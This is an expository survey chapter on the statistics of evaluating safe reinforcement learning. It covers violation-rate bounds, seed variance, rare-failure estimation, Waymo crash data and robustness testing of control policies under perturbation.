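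In the experiment, a simulated car merges into motorway traffic. The traffic switches at random between regimes that differ in density, speed, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the noise in the car's observations. A violation is a collision or near-collision. The baseline is a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that learns the value of each available action. It was trained for 20,000 steps with ten seeds.

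Tomashevskiy adds a component that estimates the current regime from recent observations and forecasts it a short time ahead. The component then compares the size of the predicted shift with that of shifts from which the agent has recovered. When the predicted shift is larger, one variant penalises risky actions in the reward, and another uses a shield, a safety filter that replaces actions whose risk exceeds a tightened threshold. A third does both.

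| Method | Early rate | Peak rate | Late rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN alone | 6.90% | 8.40% | 6.98% |
| Reward penalty | 5.60% | 4.15% | 5.98% |
| Shield | 5.10% | 3.35% | 3.08% |
| Both | 4.40% | 5.35% | 4.02% |

Tomashevskiy concludes from the table that the shield alone is best at suppressing bursts and that the combined method mainly helps just after a change. The design does not support the second conclusion. In these runs the traffic has a 50% chance of switching at every step, so each 1,000-step early window contains about 500 changes, and nearly every step falls into both early and late windows. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the windows can contain further changes and do not measure recovery from an isolated one. For DQN alone the early and late rates are almost identical, as expected if they describe the same steps. The late windows do leave out the first 3,000 steps of the run,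 so the drop in the shield's rate from 5.10% to 3.08% may reflect learning over the run. The combined method also reduces the late rate by more (42%) than the early rate (36%).

The conclusion about bursts has a worse problem because the reported rates are inconsistent. Each early window is a stretch of 1,000 consecutive steps, and the peak is the highest rate in any such stretch, so the average early rate cannot exceed the peak. Yet the shield has an average early rate of 5.10% and a peak of 3.35%, and the reward penalty has an average early rate of 5.60% and a peak of 4.15%. Either the two columns cover different parts of the runs or one of them contains an error. The results are still reasonable evidence that the combined method lowers violations in general. The evaluation does not include a full analysis of the task, so it is unknown how much driving performance the method gives up. A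 car that hesitates to merge would also have fewer near misses.

Tomashevskiy also plots the probability of a violation against the time since the most recent change, so each step is counted for only one change. When switches come every second step on average, however, fewer than one change in a thousand is followed by ten steps without another, so there is very little data beyond that point. Tomashevskiy repeated the early-rate measurement with less frequent switches, but even at the lowest frequency, one every 100 steps on average, each early window still contains about ten changes.

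Measuring recovery requires a gap between changes that is longer than the late window, here at least 5,000 steps. A run of 20,000 steps then has room for three changes, or thirty over ten seeds, and precise estimates would need more runs. Scheduling the changes is better than making them at random, because random gaps will often be too short. Each run also needs a control run with the same seed and no change, since a policy that is still learning would become safer over 5,000 steps anyway. The effect of the change at each later time is the difference in violation rate between the two runs.

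## How many trials a safety claim needs

Tomilin and colleagues test each policy they train in CRAX on 128 episodes. A policy that breaks a constraint in 1% of episodes would still complete all 128 without a violation more than a quarter of the time, so a test with no violations doesn't establish that the policy's true violation rate is zero.

### After zero violations

If each episode contains a violation with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of $n$ clean episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

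$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Clean episodes | 95% upper bound on the episode violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

Eckel and colleagues ran ten test episodes per seed and Sun and colleagues ran thirty, so even with no violations, their tests could not have ruled out fairly high violation rates. For most physical machines, it is impractical to run enough trials to establish a bound of one in a million. If a drone flight lasts a minute, the three million flights needed would take 5.7 years of continuous flying.

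The 95% describes the test. Any policy with a violation rate above 2.3% had less than a 5% chance of completing 128 episodes without a violation. Calculating the probability that this policy's rate is below 2.3% also requires an assumption about how plausible each rate was before the test. If all rates were equally plausible, the 95% bound is also 2.3%.

The choice of formula matters for rare events. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound on the failure probability after zero failures, based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages. Setting its expression, $2e^{-2np^2}$, to 5% gives a bound of about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$, which is 12% for 128 episodes. A bound of one in a million would take 1.8 trillion episodes. The bound is loose because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any quantity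 between 0 and 1, including quantities that vary far more than a rare event does.

Both formulas assume independent episodes. A deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator behaves identically from identical starts, so 128 repeats of one start count as a single trial. Time steps within an episode are not independent trials either. In one episode in 50, Policy B from the earlier example violates its height limit by staying below it for all 1,000 steps. It therefore has a 7.5% chance of completing 128 episodes without a violation. Counting those 128,000 clean steps as separate trials would put its step violation rate below 0.0023%, although the true rate is 2%.

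The bound also assumes one test per policy. If a team tests twenty versions that each have a violation rate of 2.3%, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have no violations in its 128-episode test. If the team picks a version because of that result, the version needs a new test.

Running more episodes does not correct for a faulty monitor. Peng and colleagues recorded no violations in 5,775 episodes of the tableware tasks, which gives an upper bound of about 0.05% on the violation rate. This bound applies only to violations that the monitor detects, and to the average rate across seven policies.

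### When there are some violations

With $k$ violations in $n$ episodes, the exact binomial interval (the Clopper–Pearson interval) runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

$$\Pr(X \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad \Pr(X \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025,$$

and $X$ is the number of violations in $n$ independent episodes, so that $\Pr(X = j \mid p) = \binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}$. At rates below $p_L$ a count as high as $k$ would be surprising, and at rates above $p_U$ a count as low as $k$ would be.

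| Violations | Episodes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 0% | 0% to 2.8% |
| 1 | 128 | 0.8% | 0.02% to 4.3% |
| 3 | 128 | 2.3% | 0.5% to 6.7% |
| 30 | 1,280 | 2.3% | 1.6% to 3.3% |

The first row ends at 2.8% instead of 2.3% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

Comparing two policies takes more episodes than bounding one. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between violation rates of 1% and 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 2,300 episodes of each policy. With 128 episodes each, the expected numbers of violations are 1.3 and 2.6, and the worse policy will often have fewer violations.

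### One trained policy or a training method

Running more episodes makes the safety estimate for one trained policy more precise. A claim about a training method, for example that PPO-Lagrangian produces safe drone controllers, also has to cover the policies the method would produce from other random seeds.

Let $p_s$ be the violation rate of the policy from seed $s$, and let $\tau^2$ be the variance of these rates across seeds. With $S$ seeds and $m$ episodes for each, the average violation rate has variance

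$$\frac{\tau^2}{S} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_s(1-p_s)]}{S\,m}.$$

Running more episodes per seed shrinks only the second term. Treating all the episodes as $Sm$ independent trials divides $\tau^2$ by $Sm$ as well, which makes the result look far more certain than it is.

Suppose ten seeds produce nine policies with no violations and one that breaks the constraint in half of its 128 episodes. The total is 64 violations in 1,280 episodes, or 5%, and pooling the episodes gives an interval of roughly 4% to 6%. But only one of the ten training runs went wrong, and the exact interval for the share of runs that go wrong is 0.3% to 45%. Testing each policy on a million episodes would barely change that interval.

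The gap is just as wide if nothing goes wrong in any of the ten policies' 1,280 episodes. The pooled bound is then 0.23%, but up to 26% of training runs could still produce a dangerous policy. Lowering that second bound to 1% takes 299 training runs without a dangerous policy. That many runs is not feasible on physical robots, but it is in a fast simulator. A run of plain PPO on CRAX's robot-arm task takes 13 minutes on one graphics processor, so 299 runs take about 65 hours.

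An engineer who plans to use one particular policy can ignore the other seeds and run all the test episodes on that policy. If the engineer chose it because it scored the best of ten policies, the test should use new episodes.

### Twenty seeds in CRAX

To find out how many seeds are enough, Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm with 20 seeds on the easiest level of every task. They calculated the 95% confidence interval around the mean final score and expressed its half-width as a percentage of the mean. Across tasks, algorithms, and both reward and cost, the half-width averaged about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

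Further seeds helped less, and the benefit depended on the task. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on the two easiest navigation tasks but still around 30% on Push, Lift and Pathway, where some runs never learned a useful policy.

A narrow interval from few seeds can also be wrong. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 did not. A researcher who stopped at three seeds could not have detected this from the results.

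With a half-width of 22%, a mean cost of 24 has an interval from about 19 to 29, so it does not establish that the method meets the cost budget of 25 on average. The mean would have to be below about 20.5 for the whole interval to lie under 25. CRAX's safety test does not account for this uncertainty, so some methods that passed narrowly could fail with new seeds. Expressing the half-width as a percentage of the mean is also misleading when the mean is close to zero. A mean cost of 0.4 with a half-width of 200% has an interval that reaches only 1.2, far below the budget.

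### Averages that leave out the worst runs

Researchers in reinforcement learning often report an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends it for comparing returns. One run with an exceptionally high return can pull an ordinary mean far from the typical result, and with only a few runs, the ranking of two algorithms may depend on that run.

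The interquartile mean discards the extreme runs, which are often the ones that matter for violations. In the ten-seed example, the interquartile mean of the violation rates is zero because the one dangerous policy is in the discarded top quarter. Any method that produces dangerous policies less than a quarter of the time can score zero. The interquartile mean is a reasonable summary of reward, but a summary of violations needs the ordinary mean, the worst seed's result and the number of seeds over budget.

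Bootstrap intervals have a related weakness. A bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from the existing runs, with replacement, so some runs are repeated and others are left out. It calculates the statistic for that sample, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of results. When a benchmark has several tasks, Agarwal and colleagues resample each task's runs separately, which they call stratified bootstrapping. They use 50,000 resamples for overall scores.

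*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the method as the default for most comparisons because it needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But it generally needs more runs to give a tight interval than Student's t, the textbook interval for roughly bell-shaped data. Agarwal and colleagues also found that intervals for single tasks need many more runs than intervals for a whole benchmark before they contain the true value close to 95% of the time.

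Resampling can't produce a failure that never occurred. If all ten seeds are clean, so is every resample, and the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%, while the exact binomial upper bound on the share of bad runs is 26%. If one seed is bad, about a third of the resamples leave it out, and the bootstrap interval for the mean violation rate is 0% to 15%. This interval describes the method better than the pooled interval of 4% to 6%, but it still depends on one bad seed.

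### Searching for rare failures

Waiting for failures to happen is slow, so engineers use simulations that steer towards them. Corso and colleagues describe the problem in terms of a sequence of disturbances $\mathbf{x}$, such as gusts, with a natural probability $p(\mathbf{x})$. Falsification means finding any sequence that makes the system break its constraint. Finding the most probable such sequence is harder. Estimating the failure rate means adding up the probabilities of all such sequences.

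An adversarial search starts from a measure of how close the system came to failing, such as the drone's smallest distance above its height limit. An optimiser then changes the gusts to reduce that distance. Alternatively, a second learning agent controls the wind and receives a reward for making the drone fail. In adaptive stress testing, this agent's reward also includes the logarithm of each gust's probability and a penalty if the flight ends without a failure. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the agent learns to look for likely failures. The same techniques can search for the worst error in a model instead of the worst wind.

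A failure found this way proves that the system can fail and often shows the engineer what to fix, but it does not give a failure rate. If half of the search's attempts end in a crash, that reflects how good the search is. Even the probability of the most likely failure can be far below the total failure rate. Suppose the most likely fatal gust sequence has a probability of one in a million, and 5,000 other fatal sequences each have a probability of one in ten million. The failure rate is then about 500 in a million.

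A search that finds no failures does not give a failure rate either, because the $3/n$ bound applies to gusts drawn at their natural frequencies, and a search deliberately departs from those. Engineers can instead report coverage, which is how thoroughly the tested sequences fill the space of possible sequences. But coverage has no fixed relation to the failure rate, because the untested part may contain no failures or all of them.

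### From failures to a rate

Importance sampling makes failures more common in simulation and then corrects for having done so. The simulator draws $N$ disturbance sequences from an altered distribution $q$. Each failure then gets a weight $w_i$, which is its natural probability divided by its probability under $q$, so a failure that the simulator made more common counts for less. With $F$ as the set of sequences that caused a failure, the estimate is

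$$w_i = \frac{p(\mathbf{x}_i)}{q(\mathbf{x}_i)}, \qquad \hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in F} w_i.$$

Consider a drone that drops below its limit only if strong gusts hit it at three critical moments, each with an independent probability of 1%. The true failure rate is $0.01^3$, or one in a million. An engineer raises the probability of each gust to 50% in the simulator, so about one flight in eight fails. Each of these failures has a weight of $(0.01/0.5)^3 = 0.000008$. If 120 of 1,000 simulated flights fail, the estimate is

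$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{120 \times 0.000008}{1000} = 0.96 \text{ in a million},$$

with an approximate 95% interval of 0.8 to 1.1 in a million. Ordinary simulation would need about 140 million flights for similar precision.

In this example, making all three gusts certain would be even better. Every flight would fail with a weight of one in a million, so the estimate would have no error. In general, the ideal $q$ draws only failures, in proportion to their natural probability. Constructing it requires knowing the failure rate the engineer is trying to estimate, so practical methods approximate it. The cross-entropy method, for example, simulates a batch of flights, shifts $q$ towards the worst 1% to 20%, and repeats.

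The estimate can be precise but wrong if the drone has a second way to fail. Suppose its height sensor also freezes on one flight in 100,000, and the drone then drops too low if none of the three gusts is strong. The true failure rate is now about 10.7 in a million. The engineer's simulator makes calm flights rarer, so 1,000 flights have only about a 0.1% chance of including this failure, and the estimate will almost always stay near one in a million with the same narrow interval. If the failure did appear, its weight of 7.8 would raise the estimate to nearly 0.8%. Corso and colleagues treat large weights as a sign that $q$ is a poor choice, but a weight this large would almost never appear among the observed failures here.

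Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into several common ones. The engineer simulates 1,000 flights, keeps the 100 that came closest to the height limit, copies them back up to 1,000, and makes small random changes to the gusts. The engineer repeats this until flights start to fail, then multiplies the proportions from each stage. Six stages with a proportion of one in ten give a failure rate of one in a million from 6,000 flights. If the flights at each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate. It is larger in practice because copies resemble each other. Splitting also relies on near misses leading to failures, so it would be little help with a sensor that freezes without warning.

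When a policy is learned, testers can also use failures from earlier in the same training run, an approach Corso and colleagues credit to Uesato and colleagues (2019). Earlier versions fail more often than the finished policy but in related ways. Testers can train a classifier on those failures to predict which conditions are dangerous, then concentrate their tests of the finished policy on those conditions.

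All these estimates depend on $p$, the assumed frequency of disturbances. If the probability of strong gusts is 2% instead of 1%, the drone fails eight times in a million, and no number of simulated flights will reveal the mistake.

### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure bound to road deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet must drive $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

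Showing that a system is unsafe takes far less testing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, the system would crash about ten times in 3,300 miles.

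Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest published record, with a reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas up to June 2026. This is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance. At the national rate they used, about three deaths would be expected over that many miles. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

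Injuries are more common, so the evidence about them is stronger. The counts below follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals for Waymo's count and don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approx. 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
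| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The rate in the last row is based on three crashes, so confirming three more would double it. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't obtain the report.

Three areas have no recorded crash with a serious injury or death, and Waymo lists each as a 100% reduction. The zero-failure bound shows how much the strength of the evidence differs among them.

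| Area | Miles (millions) | Crashes at the human rate | 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate, relative to the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 30% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 158% |

The Los Angeles data support a reduction of at least 70%. In Atlanta, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having no such crash.

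The overall confidence intervals are narrow, so most of the remaining doubt concerns the comparison with human drivers. Waymo takes the human crash rates from police reports in the same areas, excludes motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate on the assumption that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo says a confidence interval for the correction is not straightforward to compute, and the published intervals leave out that uncertainty.

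Some of the 82% reduction in Waymo's injury crashes comes from cars having nobody on board. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes in federal records involved a car with no passenger. Among the more severe crashes from 2021 to 2024, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty driverless car and 44% of those with an occupied one. The figure for human drivers was 66%. If Waymo's injury crashes were scaled up by the ratio of the injury rate for occupied driverless cars to the rate for all driverless cars in Jang's sample, the reduction would shrink to about 72%. This estimate is rough because the sample has only 167 crashes and occupied trips may differ from empty ones in route and time of day.

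Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the further criticism that the human fleet includes old cars, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data are evidence against this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reductions were still 86% and 90% relative to drivers of the newest cars, which have modern assistance systems.

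Waymo calculated its own results, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, has independently checked part of the record. It compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate corresponds to about 64 crashes, so the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between roughly 60% and 76%. Clubic notes that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate. The institute's president, David Harkey, warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

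Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that aggregate figures can understate unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months, according to Infobae, because the reporting rules count any physical contact. Many of these crashes are trivial. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. But crash rates leave out robotaxis that block a junction without hitting anything, so Koopman's objection about traffic jams still holds.

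The record covers only the conditions in which the cars drove. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that these areas have practically no snow and that the comparison does not adjust for the time of day. The record also goes back to 2019, so it averages over many versions of the software. Showing from scratch that a new version's rate of serious-injury crashes is below half the human rate would take about 29 million miles without such a crash. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so its whole fleet would have to run the unproven version on public roads for around seven weeks.

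## Performance and safety under perturbation

Waymo's crash record gives little information about how its cars would handle an icy road. Testers can change the conditions on purpose, usually in a simulator, and measure how much worse the policy performs.

A policy is robust with respect to a particular quantity that should hold up and a particular set of changed conditions, called the uncertainty set. For example, a drone controller might stay within 10 centimetres of its flight path, on average, with any payload up to 0.5 kg. That does not show that it stays near the path in a strong wind, or that it never dips below its height limit with a 0.4 kg payload.

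### What a test can change

| What changes | Example for the drone |
|---|---|
| Physical parameters | A heavier payload or weaker motors |
| Actions | Noise on the thrust |
| Observations | A height sensor that reads 10 cm too high |
| Outside forces | Gusts of wind |
| Scene and instruction | A moved landing pad or a reworded command |

Changes to the scene and the instruction matter mostly for policies that work from camera images, such as the robot-arm policies that Peng and colleagues tested by moving the jars. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers most other kinds of perturbation in more than sixty simulated tasks, and can also disturb the reward during learning. Gu, Shi and colleagues found significant deficiencies in every method they tested, including those designed to be robust.

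A perturbation can stay fixed for a whole episode, like a payload, or change at every step, like a gust. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, call these the static and dynamic models of uncertainty. A test in which an adversary may change a drone's mass at every step is at least as hard as one with a fixed mass, because the adversary could keep the mass constant. The two tests have the same worst case if the policy depends only on the current state and the adversary may choose the model separately for every state and action. Physical parameters rarely vary that independently. A drone that weighs 1.3 kg at a height of 5 metres also weighs 1.3 kg at 2 metres, so a test that varies its mass from step to step requires the policy to withstand changes that cannot happen.

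### From a curve to a single score

Let $q(\pi, \omega)$ be the expected score of policy $\pi$ when the true model is $\omega$, for example its mean reward with a payload of $\omega$ kilograms. Plotting $q$ against $\omega$ gives a perturbation curve. Three common summaries reduce the curve to one number over an uncertainty set $\mathbb{D}$:

$$\text{average} = \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim \rho}\big[q(\pi,\omega)\big], \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_{\omega \in \mathbb{D}} q(\pi,\omega), \qquad \text{tail}_\alpha = \text{mean of } q \text{ over the worst share } \alpha \text{ of models}.$$

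Computing the average and the tail score requires a distribution $\rho$ for how likely each model is, but the worst case requires only the boundaries of the set. For quantities where higher is worse, such as the violation rate, the worst case is the maximum instead of the minimum.

Suppose policy A scores 100 when a parameter is within 10% of its nominal value and 0 otherwise, while policy B scores 80 at every value. If every value in the set is equally likely, the scores are as follows.

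| Uncertainty set | A, average | A, worst case | B, average and worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10% | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| ±12% | 83 | 0 | 80 |
| ±20% | 50 | 0 | 80 |

Policy A is better on both measures over ±10%, and policy B is better on both over ±20%. Over ±12%, the two measures rank the policies differently. A tester can therefore make either policy look better by choosing the width of the set.

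The tail score also depends on $\alpha$. Over ±12%, A scores 17 on the worst fifth of models and 67 on the worst half. It beats B only if the tail includes more than 83% of the models. The average depends on $\rho$ in the same way. If the parameter follows a bell curve, A averages 95 with a standard deviation of 5% but only 68 with a standard deviation of 10%.

Adding uncertain parameters also changes the scores. If A needs three independent parameters, rather than one, to be within 10% of nominal, and each varies over ±12%, its average drops from 83 to 58.

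Publishing the curve avoids most of these choices when only one parameter varies. Kim and Sreenath (2026) do this for a simulated two-legged walker in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*. They scale its mass, inertia, friction and motor torque separately from 0.5 to 1.5 times the nominal value, in steps of 0.1, and mark the range from 0.8 to 1.2 that training covered. Inside that range, plain PPO performs about as well as their method, RAPO. Outside it, PPO's performance collapses and domain randomisation only slows the decline, while RAPO loses little. Separate curves still don't show how parameters interact, since a walker that copes with extra weight or weak motors alone might fall over with both.

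### Training against one disturbance and testing with another

In 2021, Yuan and colleagues compared five control and learning methods on balancing a pole on a cart while they changed the pole's length or added random noise to the force on the cart. The methods were LQR, GP-MPC, plain PPO, PPO with domain randomisation over the pole's length, and RAP, which trains a policy against a population of adversaries that disturb its actions.

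Each robust learning method did well against the disturbance it had trained on. Domain randomisation improved on plain PPO when the pole's length changed, and RAP withstood input noise. RAP did less well when the pole's length changed, probably because random noise pushes the cart in both directions and partly cancels out, whereas a wrong length makes corrections consistently too strong or consistently too weak.

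The pole's length affected LQR and GP-MPC less than it affected the learning methods. Yuan and colleagues suggest that even an inexact model helps a controller handle similar systems. They describe the two model-based controllers as "no less resilient" to input noise than PPO or RAP, but note that GP-MPC ran at a lower control frequency to save computing time, which let noise accumulate between corrections.

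The experiment covers one task, and robustness failed to transfer for one method in one direction. In earlier simulations, RAP's developers had found some robustness to wrong parameters. The experiment therefore shows only that robustness does not always transfer.

*AgentRobustBench* (2026) found partial transfer in a very different system, a small language model that uses software tools. The model was trained with several kinds of perturbation, but not with run-time tool errors. The training still closed about 27% of the performance gap that such errors caused, apparently because the model retried more persistently. Across six tests with temporary errors, failures fell from 808 to 702. Failures in which the model omitted a required call fell from about 380 (47%) to 240 (34%), while the rest, which were wrong calls, rose slightly from about 430 to 460. If a wrong call does more harm than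 a missing one, the model may have become more robust without becoming safer.

### Random models or a trained adversary

Domain randomisation aims for good average performance over a set of models, whereas training against an adversary should give better worst-case performance. In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) tested this on five simulated robots, each with three uncertain physical parameters, such as friction, torso mass and thigh mass. They trained every policy for five million steps with ten seeds, then ran it on a uniform grid of parameter values.

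The baseline, TD3, trained only on the nominal model. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a second learning agent applies forces to the robot and earns more reward when the policy earns less. M2TD3 learns to predict the policy's score from the physical parameters, uses the predictions to look for the most harmful parameters, and trains the policy on them. Each cell gives the average score over the grid, followed by the worst score.

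| Robot | TD3 | Domain randomisation | RARL | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,600 / −124 | 7,501 / 20 | 4,651 / 960 | 5,577 / 2,323 |
| Cheetah | 2,351 / −546 | 6,170 / 2,211 | 207 / −212 | 4,001 / 2,032 |
| Hopper | 733 / 69 | 1,688 / 245 | 276 / 170 | 1,193 / 274 |
| Humanoid standing up | 100,533 / 64,577 | 110,940 / 64,887 | 104,765 / 67,822 | 109,598 / 71,901 |
| Walker | 2,965 / 114 | 4,611 / 1,318 | 2,493 / 360 | 4,311 / 2,214 |

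Domain randomisation has the best average on every robot, as expected. It also has a better worst case than RARL on the cheetah, the hopper and the walker. The paper's text states the reverse for these three robots, but its normalised and raw scores both contradict this. M2TD3 has the best worst case on every robot except the cheetah, where its deficit is not statistically significant.

The humanoid results show almost nothing about worst-case performance. M2TD3 leads TD3 by about 7,300 points, but the standard deviations across seeds are about 24,000 and 17,000. This noise also makes the overall averages unreliable, because Zouitine and colleagues express every score as a fraction of the gap between TD3 and M2TD3. On that scale, domain randomisation averages 0.52 and RARL 0.33 over all five robots, compared with 0.64 and 0.30 without the humanoid.

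The comparison may have hurt RARL because the test changes masses and friction, whereas RARL's adversary, in its original design, applies forces. RARL also learned slowly on the walker and stabilised only towards the end of training, so a longer run might have helped.

An older set of results gives domain randomisation a clearer lead over RARL. In their paper on static models, Zouitine and colleagues reprint scores from Tanabe and colleagues (2022), who developed M2TD3, for eleven combinations of robot and uncertainty set. Domain randomisation has a better worst case than RARL in ten of them and a worse one than M2TD3 in nine. For the ant with three uncertain parameters, however, domain randomisation scores 0.61 and RARL −1.28 in the older results, compared with 0.06 and 0.44 in RRLS. The two papers rank the methods differently here even though they normalise scores in the same way and take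 their uncertainty sets from the same source, so the ant results are weak evidence for either method.

More recent evidence mostly supports ranking domain randomisation above RARL, an early adversarial method. Kim and Sreenath found the same order in 2026 for a simulated drone with a swinging payload, but RAPO, a newer adversarial method that searches for bad models and trains against them, did better than both.

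The success of domain randomisation also depends on the range of models used in training. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) trained policies with no randomisation and with four increasingly wide ranges, then tested them on altered dynamics without further training. A narrow range often helped, but widening it could reduce the gain. The best width varied with both the task and the learning algorithm, so a single result for domain randomisation partly reflects the width chosen.

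### Finding the worst case

A measured worst case is only as bad as the worst model the tester found. If $\hat\omega$ is that model, then

$$q(\pi, \hat\omega) \ \ge\ \min_{\omega \in \mathbb{D}} q(\pi, \omega),$$

so the measured value is at best equal to the true worst case and otherwise too optimistic. The difference can be large. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, attacked a PPO policy for the cheetah robot by altering each number it observed by up to 0.2. Without an attack, its discounted return was 421.5.

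| How the attack chose the errors | Loss of return | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 99.7 | 24% |
| By following the gradient of an estimated value function | 141.0 | 33% |
| By looking for the largest change in the policy's behaviour | 304.4 | 72% |
| With a trained attacker | 399.2 | 95% |

The policy and the uncertainty set are the same in every row. A tester who tried only random errors would have concluded that the policy kept three-quarters of its return in the worst case.

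The trained attacker is not always the strongest. With errors of up to 0.1, it lowered the performance of WocaR-PPO, a policy with built-in protection, by 3.0 points, while the search for the largest change in behaviour lowered it by 8.8. Testers should therefore run several kinds of search, report the largest loss, and state how much computation each search used.

The simplest way to search physical parameters is with a grid. With ten values per parameter, two parameters need 100 models, but six need a million. A grid can also miss a failure between its points. If a payload's swing makes the drone unstable only when the payload weighs between 0.33 and 0.37 kg, a grid with steps of 0.1 kg will miss it. Testing only the two ends of a range is riskier still. Kim and Sreenath's walker did better with its inertia scaled to 0.5 than to 0.6, although 0.5 is further from nominal.

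The edges of a grid also need checking. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson list the worst models their search found for a humanoid with two uncertain masses. The starting policy did worst at masses of 7.21 and 14.41. All the listed values fit a ten-by-ten grid that stops one step short of the upper limits, which are 8 and 16 in RRLS. The starting policy's worst model was therefore at the top corner of the grid, and a worse one may well lie in the strip that the search apparently left out.

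Optimised search concentrates tests on settings where the policy already does badly. CMA-ES, a standard method, shifts its sampling towards the most harmful settings after each batch, much like the cross-entropy method. It can handle more parameters than a grid because it does not need ten values for every parameter. But it can settle on one region where the policy does badly and miss another where the policy does worse.

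Zouitine and colleagues compared grid search and CMA-ES inside a training method called IWOCS, which trains a policy, finds the model in which it does worst, trains another policy for that model, combines the policies and repeats. On a scale where TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, the worst-case score averaged 2.04 with grid search and 1.88 with CMA-ES. With only two or three uncertain parameters, CMA-ES therefore did almost as well with less computation. The comparison may slightly favour grid search, since the final test also used a grid.

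Random variation between episodes creates the opposite error, making the worst case look worse than it is. Suppose a policy has a true mean score of 80 in each of the 1,000 models in a grid, and its average over five test episodes has a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the 1,000 averages will typically be about 64. Running new episodes on the apparently worst model corrects this error, but it does not reveal a worse model that the search missed.

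### The largest perturbation a policy tolerates

Instead of fixing the uncertainty set and measuring the loss, a tester can fix an acceptable loss $\beta$ and look for the largest set that stays within it. For sets $\mathbb{D}_\epsilon$ that grow with a single number $\epsilon$, the answer is

$$\epsilon^*(\beta) = \max\Big\{\epsilon : q(\pi, \omega_0) - \min_{\omega \in \mathbb{D}_\epsilon} q(\pi,\omega) \le \beta\Big\},$$

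where $\omega_0$ is the nominal model. An engineer may find it easier to state an acceptable loss than to justify a range of payloads. The result, such as "up to 0.4 kg", is also easy to compare with what customers will attach.

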